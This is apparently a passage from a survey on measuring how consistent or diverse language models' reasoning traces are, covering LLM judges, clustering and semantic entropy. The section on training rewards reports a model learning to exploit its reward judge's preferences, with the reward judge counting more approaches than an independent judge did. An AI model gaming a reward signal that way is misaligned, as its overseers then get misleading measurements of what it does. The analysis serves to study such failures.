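The judge clearly did better than guessing. It recognised 82% of the diverse pairs, but it also wrongly called 26% of the same-path pairs diverse. In an ordinary set of samples, where most pairs may follow the same path, these errors can outnumber the real differences.

This affects the comparison of metrics described in the section on step alignment. The same judge called 27% of randomly chosen pairs different, and 53% of the pairs chosen by RPD. If d is the true share of different pairs and the error rates carry over, the judge would call this share different:

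0.82d + 0.26(1 − d)

Setting this equal to 0.27 gives d of about 2%, and 0.53 gives about 48%. Nearly all the "different" verdicts on random pairs could therefore be false alarms. The 2% is very rough, because the false-alarm rate comes from 50 hand-picked pairs and could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the metrics, but it widens the gap between RPD and random choice. More seriously, the judge read summaries as well as full solutions, and RPD also works from summaries by Qwen3-14B, so the judge may have favoured metrics that rely on the same summaries.

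Lee and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's judgments with the 80 human reference labels described in the first section. They had written the judge's prompt using other problems, so these labels were a fair test. The judge matched 68 of the 80 labels (85%). It matched 62 of the 64 labels on which the two annotators had agreed. On the 16 disputed pairs, for which the researchers had supplied the labels themselves, it matched only 6, which is no better than tossing a coin.

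A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, also matched 85% of the labels but made different mistakes. It matched 57 of the 64 undisputed pairs and therefore 11 of the disputed ones. Two judges can have the same overall score even if one is nearly perfect on easy pairs and guesses on hard ones, while the other makes errors more evenly.

The study compares the judge's 85% with the 80% agreement between annotators, but the 85% measures agreement with the final labels. A more comparable figure is the judge's average agreement with an individual annotator. On each disputed pair, one annotator answered "same" and the other "different", so any judge agrees with exactly one of them. GPT-5.2's average agreement is therefore (62 + 8)/80 = 87.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5's is 81%. By this measure, both judges agreed with annotators at least as often as annotators agreed with each other.

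Sun and colleagues got a much worse result. They gave GPT-5.6 the same three-grade rubric as their volunteers and had it grade English–Chinese pairs.

| Measured against the human grades | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 as judge | 0.235 |
| Structural similarity S | 0.419 |
| Order consistency τ | 0.413 |
| Whole-trace similarity | 0.129 |

The judge agreed with an individual volunteer 57.6% of the time, while volunteers agreed with each other 63.3% of the time. Adding the judge as another annotator cut Krippendorff's alpha from 0.462 to 0.237. One extra rater can have a large effect because, on an item with two volunteers, two of the three pairs of raters include the judge.

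GPT-5.6 never used the lowest grade, "substantially different". For one multiple-choice question, one trace worked by elimination, while the other identified the right answer directly. All the volunteers called the reasoning substantially different, but GPT-5.6 called it the same.

The judge matched the human majority exactly only 42.2% of the time. The study also reports that it was within one grade of the majority 95.6% of the time, but a judge that always answered "partially different", the middle of the three grades, would score 100% on that measure.

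These results probably come from fewer than the 60 pairs the paper states. 42.2% and 95.6% don't correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 60, but they do match 19 and 43 out of 45, and the reported p-values also fit about 45 pairs. The judge was tested on the first round of annotation, and the volunteers later labelled another batch, which may explain the difference.

With 45 pairs, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.06 to 0.50 for the judge's correlation and 0.14 to 0.63 for S's. The intervals overlap, and Sun and colleagues claim only that S is at least as faithful to human judgment as the judge. The overlap doesn't prove that the two are equally good, though. Because both scores cover the same pairs, testing the difference between their correlations would be more informative. The study used such a test to compare S with whole-trace similarity.

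### Why the results differ

Several differences between the studies could explain GPT-5.6's weak result. A general lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause, since GPT-5.6 is newer than GPT-5.2 and far more capable than Qwen3-14B.

The three-grade rubric counts missing remarks, merged steps and changes of order as differences, but a judge comparing only the approach can ignore them. A judge that treated them as differences in presentation only would grade too high, which is consistent with GPT-5.6 avoiding the lowest grade. The structural score S has an advantage here because it falls when steps are missing or merged.

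**The choice of pairs.** Ju's hand-picked pairs and Lee's selected problems probably included fewer borderline cases than the pairs that Sun and colleagues sampled across the full range of two similarity scores. This could have a large effect on measured agreement. If half of Lee's pairs had been disputed, and GPT-5.2 had kept its existing accuracy rates for disputed and undisputed pairs, its overall agreement would have fallen from 85% to about 67%.

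Lee and colleagues noticed that their judge too readily called traces different, and they changed the prompt until it stopped. Sun's judge, which tended to call different traces the same, received the rubric written for human readers, and the paper doesn't describe changing it to correct this. A rule against merging might have helped, as Lee's rule against splitting did. Judges don't all err in the same direction, so a prompt that corrects one model could make another worse.

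**Language.** Only Sun's judge had to compare traces across languages. A model may treat a substantive difference as a difference in translation. The study doesn't report the judge's grades for either the 12 English–English pairs that its volunteers labelled or the English–Spanish pairs, so the effect of language is unknown.

**Noisy labels.** Correcting for the unreliability of the English–Chinese grades, as in the first section, raises the judge's correlation only from 0.235 to 0.30. S had a correlation of 0.419 with the same labels, so noise alone is a poor explanation for the judge's low correlation.

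A researcher could test most of these explanations by running one judge with both rubrics on both sets of pairs. If the judge's agreement with readers changed mainly with the rubric, the main cause would be the question put to the judge. If it changed mainly with the set of pairs, the cause would be how the pairs were selected, their language or their labels.

The effect of the question also appears in a much simpler task. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) used a language model to decide whether single sentences express doubt about the preceding reasoning. On 400 sentences, half of which expressed doubt, the model's verdicts agreed closely with the majority of four annotators (kappa 0.87). Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" are strong clues to doubt, whereas no comparable clue shows that two long traces use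 the same strategy.

### Paraphrases test only half the task

One way to check a judge without collecting many human labels is to paraphrase some traces and measure how often the judge calls the original and the paraphrase equivalent. A judge that accepts 95 out of 100 such pairs can usually ignore changes of wording, which embeddings often fail to do. But this test doesn't show whether the judge can recognize when two explanations differ, because a program that always answered "equivalent" would accept all 100.

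A test that contains only equivalent pairs can't show whether a judge detects real differences. In Ju's table, such a test would include only the same-path pairs and leave out the nine different-path pairs that the judge missed. GPT-5.6 might well do better than Ju's judge on paraphrases because it so rarely reports a substantial difference.

Pairs of traces that reason differently are easy to add, but they need to be hard enough to tell apart. Traces about unrelated problems would show only that the judge can recognise a topic. Two solutions to the same problem, like Traces A and C, are a better test of whether it can distinguish approaches. Pairing Trace A with a copy that replaces "twice" with "once" would test whether it can distinguish claims. Reporting the results for equivalent and different pairs separately would show how often the judge calls equivalent traces different and how often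 it calls different traces equivalent.

Even a paraphrase may or may not count as the same explanation, depending on the definition. von Recum and colleagues had a language model rewrite the beginnings of reasoning traces while keeping their content, and compared 100 of the rewrites with the originals by hand. The original model then continued from the rewritten text. About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces expressed doubt, compared with about 7% in the rewritten ones. Of the seven kinds of change they tested, paraphrasing also caused the most consistent drop in correct answers. A judge comparing only the approach should call the original and the paraphrase the same, even though the paraphrase loses some information about where the model hesitated or checked its work.

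### Order, repetition and consistency

A judge's verdict on two traces shouldn't depend on which one it reads first. The simplest check is to swap them and ask again. Sun and colleagues randomised the order of the traces for their English–Spanish volunteers, and average grades were almost identical either way (1.29 and 1.28). They report no such comparison for GPT-5.6, and Ju and colleagues don't report a swapped run of their pair judge. A judge that sorts solutions into groups could also be affected by their order in the list and by which eight solutions it reads together.

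Lee and colleagues provide a little more evidence on repeatability. They ran the judge that selects suitable problems five times on 50 human-labeled problems. Its precision (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) was 0.96, and its recall (the share of actual positives it found) was 0.87. These results are good, but they don't report how much the figures varied between runs or how often individual verdicts changed. The judge also had an easier task than comparing complete traces, because it read short plans.

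Changing the judge is a harsher test. The same study used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 to count the approaches in a small model's solutions before training and after four kinds of training. Both judges found a large drop in the number of approaches after every kind of training. But the differences between the four trained versions were small, and the judges ranked them differently. The version with the most approaches according to GPT-5.2 had the fewest according to Claude.

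Verdicts on pairs can also break transitivity: P matches Q and Q matches R, but P differs from R. This can happen often even with a moderate error rate. Take three solutions that all use the same approach, and suppose the judge wrongly calls each pair different 26% of the time, as Ju's did. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly one of the three verdicts is wrong is

3 × 0.26 × 0.74² ≈ 0.43

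The verdicts would then contradict each other in 43% of such triples. Real errors are probably not independent, since one oddly written solution could cause two of them. The true rate may therefore be quite different. This rate would be easy to measure on any set of samples, but neither Ju's validation nor Sun's measures it.

A judge that sorts solutions into groups can't produce this contradiction, because each solution belongs to exactly one group. But if P resembles Q, Q resembles R, and P hardly resembles R, the judge still has to choose a group for Q, and the output doesn't show that the choice was close. Sorting the solutions again in a different order would reveal such cases.

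### When a verdict becomes a training reward

A judge that works well for measurement may stop working once a model is trained to satisfy it. Lee and colleagues found this when they tried to make a model use a wider range of approaches.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning, which samples answers from a model and adjusts it so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a judge grouped the correct ones by approach. Each correct solution received a bonus on top of its reward for correctness. In one version, the bonus was 1/√n, where n is the number of solutions in its group, so solutions with rarer approaches received more.

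If all eight solutions are correct and fall into one group, each earns 1/√8, for a total of about 2.8. If they fall into two groups of four, each earns 1/2, for a total of 4. The model can get this larger total either by finding a second approach or by writing the same approach in a way that the judge mistakes for a second one.

GPT-5.2 was too expensive to use throughout training, so a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, supplied the reward. GPT-5.2 served as an independent check, since it was not used in training. The table gives the expected number of different approaches in 16 correct solutions, according to each judge.

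| Training | GPT-5.2, independent | Qwen3.5, source of the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| With a bonus of 1/√n | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| With a smoothed version of 1/√n | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| With a bonus of 1/n | 1.49 | 1.71 |

According to GPT-5.2, all three bonuses left the model with fewer approaches than training for correct answers alone did. With the 1/√n bonus, GPT-5.2 measured a 38% drop in the number of approaches during training, but the judge that gave the reward measured only an 18% drop. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit that judge's preferences instead of using more approaches.

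The strongest support for this is the change in which judge gave the higher count. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen3.5 in the untrained model and the one trained only for correct answers, but Qwen3.5 counted more in all three models trained with a bonus. A general loss of variety can't easily explain the reversal, because training for correct answers also reduced variety but didn't reverse the order. Variation between training runs is also unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's low counts. When Lee and colleagues repeated the training for correct answers with three random seeds, the average was 1.71 with a standard deviation of 0.09, well above the 1.43 to 1.50 of the models trained with a bonus.

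Still, the model didn't exploit the judge very successfully. Even by Qwen3.5's count, training with the three bonuses produced about as many approaches as training for correct answers alone, and fewer than the untrained model had. The scores also don't show which features of the solutions misled the judge. The paper reports human agreement for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 but not for Qwen3.5, so part of the problem may be that the smaller judge was less accurate to begin with. The experiment also covers only one small model. Reading a sample of solutions that Qwen3.5 separated and GPT-5.2 merged would help determine what the model had learned.

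Even a judge that always recognized when approaches differed might reward poor reasoning, because the bonus required only a correct final answer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Llama models kept more varied outputs during training than Qwen models but improved less on new problems. The Llama models' reasoning steps often failed to support their answers. Two solutions can differ in approach simply because one doesn't work, and a judge told to ignore correctness would count both.

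## How are many sampled traces grouped and scored?

Most of the methods so far compare two traces at a time. Ten samples from one prompt form 45 pairs, but a researcher usually wants a single figure for how consistent all ten are. There are several ways to combine the pairwise verdicts into one figure, and they can give different results from the same verdicts.

### Three ways to get one figure

The simplest figure is *mean pairwise agreement*. For n samples, let s(i, j) be 1 if samples i and j match and 0 if they don't. Then:

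mean pairwise agreement = (sum of s(i, j) over all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The formula also works with graded scores. Kuhn and colleagues used it with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, as a baseline for their own method.

The other two figures require sorting the samples into *semantic clusters*, which are groups of outputs treated as having one meaning. A researcher can simply count the clusters or compute the *semantic entropy*, which also depends on their sizes:

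H = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

P(c) is the share of cluster c, and the sum runs over all clusters. Semantic entropy is 0 when every sample falls in one cluster. It reaches its maximum, log n, when n equally weighted samples each form their own cluster. The unit is bits when the logarithms are base 2.

The number of clusters and the entropy can rank two questions differently. Ten traces that split five and five have two clusters and an entropy of 1 bit. Ten that split eight, one and one have three clusters but an entropy of only 0.92 bits, because most of them agree. The first set therefore looks more consistent by cluster count but slightly less consistent by entropy.

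There are also two ways to compute a cluster's share. One counts samples and the other weights them by probability:

- counting: P(c) = (number of samples in c) / n
- weighting: P(c) = (sum of p(s) over samples in c) / (sum of p(s) over all samples)

Here p(s) is the probability the model assigned to the whole text s, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94 (with natural logarithms). Grouping the first two gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33.

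Kuhn and colleagues' published formula for estimating entropy from samples differs from this definition. It averages −log P(c) over the clusters with equal weight, which would give 1.20 instead of 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this in the later version by weighting each cluster by its probability. They also introduced the counting version, for models that don't reveal token probabilities, and found that it detected wrong answers about as well as the probability-weighted one. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* explains that this is because the two versions give clusters almost identical shares on average when answers are short.

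This may not hold for long traces. Suppose two traces of 1,000 tokens each differ by 0.05 in average log-probability per token. Their total log-probabilities then differ by 50, so the more probable trace gets e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the weight of the other. The weighted entropy would be practically 0 even if the traces gave different explanations. Farquhar and colleagues use the average log-probability per token instead of the total, which reduces the ratio to about 1.05. Weighting then gives nearly the same result as counting, so counting is the more sensible choice for traces.

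### When the matches don't form groups

Clustering assumes that if P matches Q and Q matches R, then P matches R. This can fail under a similarity cut-off or the loose entailment rule. The table shows how three methods score such a case.

| Method | Clusters | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link every match | P, Q and R together | entropy 0 |
| Require all members of a cluster to match | P and Q together, R alone (or P alone, Q and R together) | entropy 0.918 bits |
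| Mean pairwise agreement | none needed | 2/3 |

The second entropy comes from shares of 2/3 and 1/3:

H = −(2/3 × log₂ 2/3 + 1/3 × log₂ 1/3) = 0.918 bits

The same three verdicts can therefore produce a score of perfect consistency or more than half the 1.585-bit maximum entropy for three samples. If all members of a group must match, Q could be grouped with either P or R. The choice doesn't change the entropy here, but it changes which traces a researcher would describe as giving the same explanation.

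*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* links every pair of matching answers and treats each connected set as a cluster. Part of its training reward depends on the probability of the cluster that contains the correct answer, so one false link could make wrong answers count as correct.

The chance of a false link grows with the sample. If two groups of five traces give different explanations and the test wrongly matches 2% of differing pairs, the chance of at least one false link among the 25 pairs across the groups is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%, assuming independent errors. One false link merges all ten traces. Requiring every member to match can instead split traces that belong together. If ten traces all give the same explanation and the test misses 2% of true matches, again independently, the chance of at least one miss among the 45 pairs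 is about 60%, and one miss is enough to split the group.

Kuhn and colleagues, and later Farquhar and colleagues, use *greedy assignment* instead. The algorithm compares each sample in turn with the first member of every existing cluster. The sample joins a cluster if the two match and starts a new cluster if it matches none. Ten samples that all match need only 9 comparisons this way, instead of 45.

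However, the result can depend on the order of the samples. If P comes first, Q joins it, but R doesn't match P and starts a second cluster, giving an entropy of 0.918 bits. If Q comes first, both P and R join it and the entropy is 0. Q comes first in two of the six possible orders, so a random shuffle would give an entropy of 0 a third of the time. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters might depend on the order, but report that the groups usually looked clear-cut when they inspected them. But their samples were mostly a few words long, and borderline matches are probably more common between whole arguments.

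### Grouping the steps of 1,000 traces

In an experiment with real reasoning traces, researchers ran into the linking problem on a large scale. They sampled 1,000 traces for each of seven prompts, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for six prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other. To cluster individual steps rather than whole traces, they used a program to split each trace into chunks of roughly one idea and an encoder to turn each chunk into an embedding.

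At first, the program merged any chunks with similar enough embeddings, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, approved further merges between clusters. Some of the resulting clusters combined entirely unrelated ideas. Each chunk resembled the next one in a chain, but the first and last chunks had very little in common. The researchers solved this by making both stages stricter:

1. A chunk can share a cluster only with chunks to which it has a cosine similarity of at least 0.75.
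2. GPT-4o-mini judges pairs of similar clusters, and an algorithm merges a set of clusters only if the model approved at least about half of the possible pairs in it.

The researchers also tried requiring approval for every pair in the second stage, but found this too strict. The final method combines the all-members rule for embeddings with a majority rule for the judge. An average trace of 316 tokens became a path through 33 clusters. Most clusters looked coherent on inspection and a few were poor, but the researchers didn't measure an error rate against human labels.

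Instead, they tested whether the clusters helped predict how an unfinished trace would end. They cut about 100 traces per prompt at random points and had the model continue each one 150 times to measure the share of correct answers. To predict this share, an algorithm searched the 1,000 stored traces for those that passed through the same clusters in the same order. Clusters that nearly always led to the same answer counted more. The prediction was a weighted average of the outcomes of the 20 best matches.

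The researchers developed this method on one competition problem and tested it on six handwritten puzzles. Averaged over the puzzles, its predictions had the smallest error of the methods they compared. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did about as well when it could read 20 of the stored traces, but clearly worse without them. Matching traces by embeddings without clusters was also clearly worse, so grouping the steps kept information about where a trace was heading that the raw embedding comparisons missed.

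The predictions were still not very good. Always guessing 50% did better than Gemini without traces and all the versions without clusters. For unfinished traces whose outcome was most uncertain, the versions without clusters did better than the clustered one, but only because they predicted between 30% and 50% for nearly everything. The unfinished traces also came from the same 1,000 that the algorithm searched, so it could match each one to its own complete version unless the researchers excluded it. Gemini with 20 traces mostly lacked this advantage. The test is also indirect evidence about meaning, because a cluster can help predict an answer even if some of its steps differ in meaning.

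The same researchers also grouped steps by strategy. A strong language model read about 100 of the 1,000 traces and listed the strategies in them, with keywords for each. A program then used the keywords to label the parts of every trace. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. In the traces, the model either converts the number to decimal and compares it with powers of two, or counts four binary digits for each base-16 digit and drops the leading zero. Many traces switched between the two strategies several times, often to check an earlier result. A method that puts each whole trace in one cluster would have to ignore one of the strategies or create a separate cluster for each combination.

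### Comparison with human-made clusters

A more direct test compares an algorithm's clusters with a person's. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* did this for short answers, using 131 questions with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one annotator sorted the answers by meaning.

The study used three measures of how well two groupings agree. To see how the measures differ, suppose a person groups P with Q and leaves R alone, while an algorithm groups all three together.

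- *Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs that both groupings join or both keep apart. Only P and Q qualify, so it is 1/3.
- The *Fowlkes–Mallows index* (FMI) considers only joined pairs. The person joined 1/3 of the pairs that the algorithm joined, and the algorithm joined all the pairs that the person joined. The index is the square root of the product of these shares, √(1/3 × 1) = 0.58.
- *Normalised mutual information* (NMI) measures how much knowing a sample's cluster in one grouping helps predict its cluster in the other. Here it is 0, because all three samples have the same cluster in the algorithm's grouping.

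Two of the methods greedily grouped answers that entailed each other. One used prompted GPT-4o-mini to check entailment, and the other used a small inference model. The rest clustered embeddings. The main algorithm for this, DBSCAN, groups answers that lie within a chosen radius of each other, provided enough of them are close together. HDBSCAN is a variant without a fixed radius.

| Method | Several meanings: FMI | NMI | Pairwise | One meaning: FMI | NMI | Pairwise |
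| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Entailment, inference model | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
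| HDBSCAN | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

When the annotator found several meanings, the inference model had the best pairwise agreement, GPT-4o-mini had the best NMI and DBSCAN had the best FMI. The study correctly concludes that entailment matches the human labels best by most measures, but entailment leads the best DBSCAN setting by only 0.01 on NMI and 0.03 on pairwise agreement. The choice of DBSCAN's radius matters much more. Increasing it from 0.05 to 0.15 merges too many answers and lowers NMI from 0.71 to 0.27, and a researcher without human labels wouldn't know which radius to choose.

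The results for questions with one meaning are suspect. If the annotator put all the answers to such a question in one cluster, an algorithm could go wrong only by splitting them, so a larger radius should usually raise the scores by causing fewer splits. But NMI falls from 0.65 to 0.25 as the radius grows, almost exactly as it does for questions with several meanings. Either the one-meaning columns contain an error or they cover different questions than their heading says, so the results for questions with several meanings are safer to rely on. Even those results depend on labels from a single annotator, and the answers are short enough to sort at a glance.

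### Entropy from embedding clusters

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal et al., 2026) replaces the entailment test with *K-medoids*, an algorithm that selects K of the sampled answers as representatives and assigns every other answer to the nearest one. This makes the grouping easier to inspect, because a person can read each cluster's representative. To choose K, the method rejects any grouping with a cluster that is too spread out, then looks for clusters that are compact and far apart. It stops adding clusters when another one brings little improvement. The final score is the weighted version of semantic entropy.

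Raveendran and colleagues tested the new method on five question-answering data sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters, with ten samples of at most 50 tokens per question. It was best or tied for best at detecting wrong answers in 15 of 20 combinations of model and data set. Many of the margins were small. For example, its AUROC for the model Falcon on TriviaQA was 0.796, compared with 0.791 for entailment clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The researchers also tuned two of the new method's settings for each combination using data that showed which answers were correct, which the entailment method didn't need.

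The clusters weren't compared with human ones, and the method has a built-in bias against finding complete agreement. It always forms at least two clusters unless all the embeddings are practically identical, so it would split ten answers that have the same meaning but different wording. If it put nine in one cluster and one in another, the entropy calculated from the number of samples in each cluster would be 0.47 bits instead of 0. Reasoning traces almost always differ in wording, so this method could hardly ever find that ten traces give the same explanation.

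### Explanations missing from the sample

Even with perfect clustering, the estimated entropy would usually be too low, because a small sample tends to miss rare explanations. Suppose a model has five possible explanations, and the second is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. The rarest has a probability of about 0.088, so ten samples have a 40% chance of missing it.

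Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in an area from a limited number of sightings. One of their solutions uses the number of species seen only once, since many single sightings suggest that more species remain unseen. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* applies this idea to clusters. With f₁ as the number of clusters that contain a single sample, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is:

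C = 1 − f₁/n

Dividing the number of observed clusters by C estimates the total number of clusters. If ten traces form clusters of five, three, one and one, then f₁ is 2, C is 0.8, and the estimated total is 4/0.8 = 5. The true total may well be higher, because unseen clusters are usually rarer than observed ones and C estimates the combined probability of the observed clusters, not the share of all clusters that have appeared.

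A related formula, the Chao–Shen estimator, corrects the entropy:

H = −Σ C·P(c) log(C·P(c)) / (1 − (1 − C·P(c))ⁿ)

Multiplying each share by C leaves some probability for unseen clusters. The denominator is the chance that a cluster of that size appears at least once in n samples. Dividing by it gives more weight to rare clusters, to make up for those the sample missed. In the example, the correction raises the entropy from 1.69 to 2.09 bits.

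The study's own version replaces C with an estimate that also uses the entailment probabilities between answers. To test it, the researchers used the weighted entropy of 100 samples as the reference value and estimated it from ten. Their version had the smallest average squared error for all five models on all four data sets. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the error was 1.64 to 2.04 with plain counting and 0.69 to 0.83 with their version. The correction overshot on three questions, where the estimated entropy was about ten times the reference value because a very rare meaning happened to appear early in the sample.

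The correction accounts only for unseen meanings and assumes that the clusters are right. If the entailment test splits paraphrases into separate clusters, the uncorrected entropy may already be too high, and the correction will raise it further. For long traces, this splitting is probably a more serious problem than unseen meanings.

### When every trace forms its own cluster

All the semantic entropy results in this section are for short answers, most of them a sentence or less. Only the experiment with 1,000 traces per prompt used reasoning traces, and it clustered their individual steps. So there is little direct evidence about the semantic entropy of whole traces, but a rough calculation suggests what would happen under a strict test.

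If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, as in the section on mutual entailment, two 40-claim traces that give the same explanation have about a 1.7% chance (0.95⁸⁰) of passing the test. Among ten such traces, there is a 47% chance that none of the 45 pairs match. With 60 claims per trace, that chance is 91%. These figures again crudely assume that the claims are independent.

If no pair matches, each of the ten clusters has a share of 1/10, and the entropy is:

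H = −10 × (1/10) × log₂(1/10) = log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits

Ten unrelated explanations would also score 3.32 bits. When every trace is in its own cluster, the score depends only on the number of samples, so twenty traces would score 4.32 bits. If this happens for every question, semantic entropy can't be used to tell which questions get more consistent explanations. The Good–Turing correction doesn't help, because f₁ equals n, which makes coverage 0, and estimating the number of clusters requires dividing by coverage.

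The weighted version would make the scores vary again, but only because of the token probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues point out that when every sample has a different meaning, clustering has no effect and semantic entropy equals the ordinary entropy of the texts. The scores would then reflect how predictable the wording was, which semantic entropy is supposed to leave out.

A looser definition of sameness, such as "same approach", would produce larger clusters. If the definition is too loose, all the traces fall into one cluster and every question scores 0. This would happen if a perfect entailment checker compared correct mathematical derivations. Mean pairwise agreement with a graded score avoids both extremes, because the average of the 45 step-alignment scores for ten traces can still vary when no pair matches exactly. Researchers who report semantic entropy should also give the number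 of samples and the cluster sizes, so that readers can recognise a score of 3.32 bits as ten clusters of one.

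## How much does reported consistency depend on the metric?

The same ten traces can get different consistency scores depending on how a researcher compares and groups them. Some of these differences are harmless because they change only the level of the scores. For example, one metric might give model X 0.8 and model Y 0.7, while another gives them 0.3 and 0.2. If the second metric instead gave X 0.2 and Y 0.3, the ranking would change too. Switching metrics can also reverse a study's conclusion, such as whether training made a model's solutions more alike.

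### Different levels and different rankings

Metrics often differ in the overall level of their scores, so scores from different metrics can't be compared directly. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), several language models rated the same texts for qualities such as political risk and justified each rating. The study compared the justifications by cosine similarity and by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Average similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.73 by cosine and from 0.15 to 0.31 by Jaccard, depending on the quality rated. Without scores for unrelated justifications, neither range shows how much the models agreed. In the multilingual study by Sun and colleagues, whole-trace and step-alignment scores also differed in level.

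Changing the encoder doesn't always matter. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) compared two similarity models on the reasons that language models gave for calling a text toxic or not, and found no significant differences. But both were versions of RoBERTa, and the paper calls for tests with other kinds of model.

The ranking of models changed with the metric in a study of Romanian legislation. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models the text of 15 legal changes and had them write the likely official justification five times for each change. They then compared the results with the real justifications. A language model judge gave GPT-5-chat and GPT-5-mini the same average score, 4.63 out of 5, but by cosine similarity GPT-5-chat ranked first of the six (0.792) and GPT-5-mini ranked last (0.735).

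The judge and ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, both scored the two GPT-5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 well above three Llama models. Across the six models' average scores, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.98 with ROUGE-1 and −0.12 with cosine similarity. The mismatch with cosine similarity may come from the encoder, a small model designed for short texts. Some of the official justifications ran to 35,000 characters, and the encoder may have processed only their openings. Without human ratings, though, the agreement between the judge and ROUGE-1 doesn't prove that their scores were right. The scores also measure closeness to an official text rather than consistency between runs. Lucau and Voicu could have measured consistency by comparing the five runs they had for each legal change.

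### Are a model's explanations more alike than people's?

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) studied 500 natural language inference items for which four experts had each chosen labels and explained them. The researchers also had four language models explain the labels, as part of a method for finding mistakes in data sets. They then measured how similar the explanations of the same label were, separately for the experts and for each model, with higher scores meaning greater similarity.

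| Explanations written by | Shared single words | Shared three-word sequences | Shared grammatical patterns | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four people | 0.313 | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.382 | 0.103 | 0.265 | 0.599 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.310 | 0.030 | 0.201 | 0.595 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.211 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.266 | 0.023 | 0.188 | 0.578 |

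The grammatical patterns are sequences of three word classes, such as article, adjective and noun. Measured by shared words, three of the four models varied more than the people did, although the difference for Llama 70B on single words was negligible. Measured by grammatical patterns and cosine similarity, all four models varied less, although Qwen 7B's cosine similarity was almost the same as the people's. Llama 8B's explanations were more alike than the people's on every measure. It wrote about twice as many explanations as the other models, so it probably repeated itself.

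These models therefore explain themselves more consistently than people when consistency is measured with embeddings, but most do not when it is measured by shared words. Averaging the measures doesn't resolve this disagreement. Zuo and colleagues also report an average over eight measures, which is nearly the same for Qwen 7B (0.337) and the people (0.339), even though Qwen 7B's explanations shared far fewer words and more grammatical patterns than the people's did.

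Each model listed all its explanations of a label in a single response, so they aren't independent samples, while the experts wrote their first explanations separately. The models were also instructed not to repeat or paraphrase an idea, which could account for much of the variety in their wording. In addition, the models explained nearly every possible label for each item, but the experts together explained only 1.76 of the three on average, so the two groups were partly explaining different labels.

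The higher cosines may also partly reflect similar style rather than similar meaning. Embeddings respond to both, and one model's explanations tend to be more alike in style than explanations by four people. A reader could test this by sorting both sets of explanations into the eight kinds of reasoning from *LiTEx* and counting how often two explanations of a label fall under the same kind.

### Can the metrics rank sets of solutions by variety?

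Lee and colleagues tested whether common metrics can identify which of two sets of solutions contains more approaches. They used 469 problems from the MATH data set for which they had found at least three workable approaches. Three base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) each wrote 32 solutions per problem, and GPT-5.2 grouped the correct ones by approach. The researchers then drew two sets of four correct solutions, one covering one more approach than the other. A metric passed if it gave the set with more approaches the higher diversity score, which guessing would do half the time.

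They tested five metrics:

- bigram distance, based on the two-word sequences that two solutions share
- Self-BLEU, which measures how much each solution's wording overlaps with the rest of the set
- cosine distance between whole-solution embeddings
- the share of equations in the set that are distinct
- Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD), the step-based distance by Ju and colleagues.

All five did well when one set had a single approach and the other had two. They did much worse when the sets had two and three approaches, or three and four. The same pattern appeared with sets of six solutions, with other encoders, and on harder problems from OlympiadBench.

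Part of the drop comes from the test's design. A perfect metric would give a pair of solutions a distance of 0 if they share an approach and 1 if they don't, then average over the six pairs in a set of four. In the table, each letter stands for one solution's approach. The last column gives the number of problems with enough solutions for the test, for Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-32B in that order.

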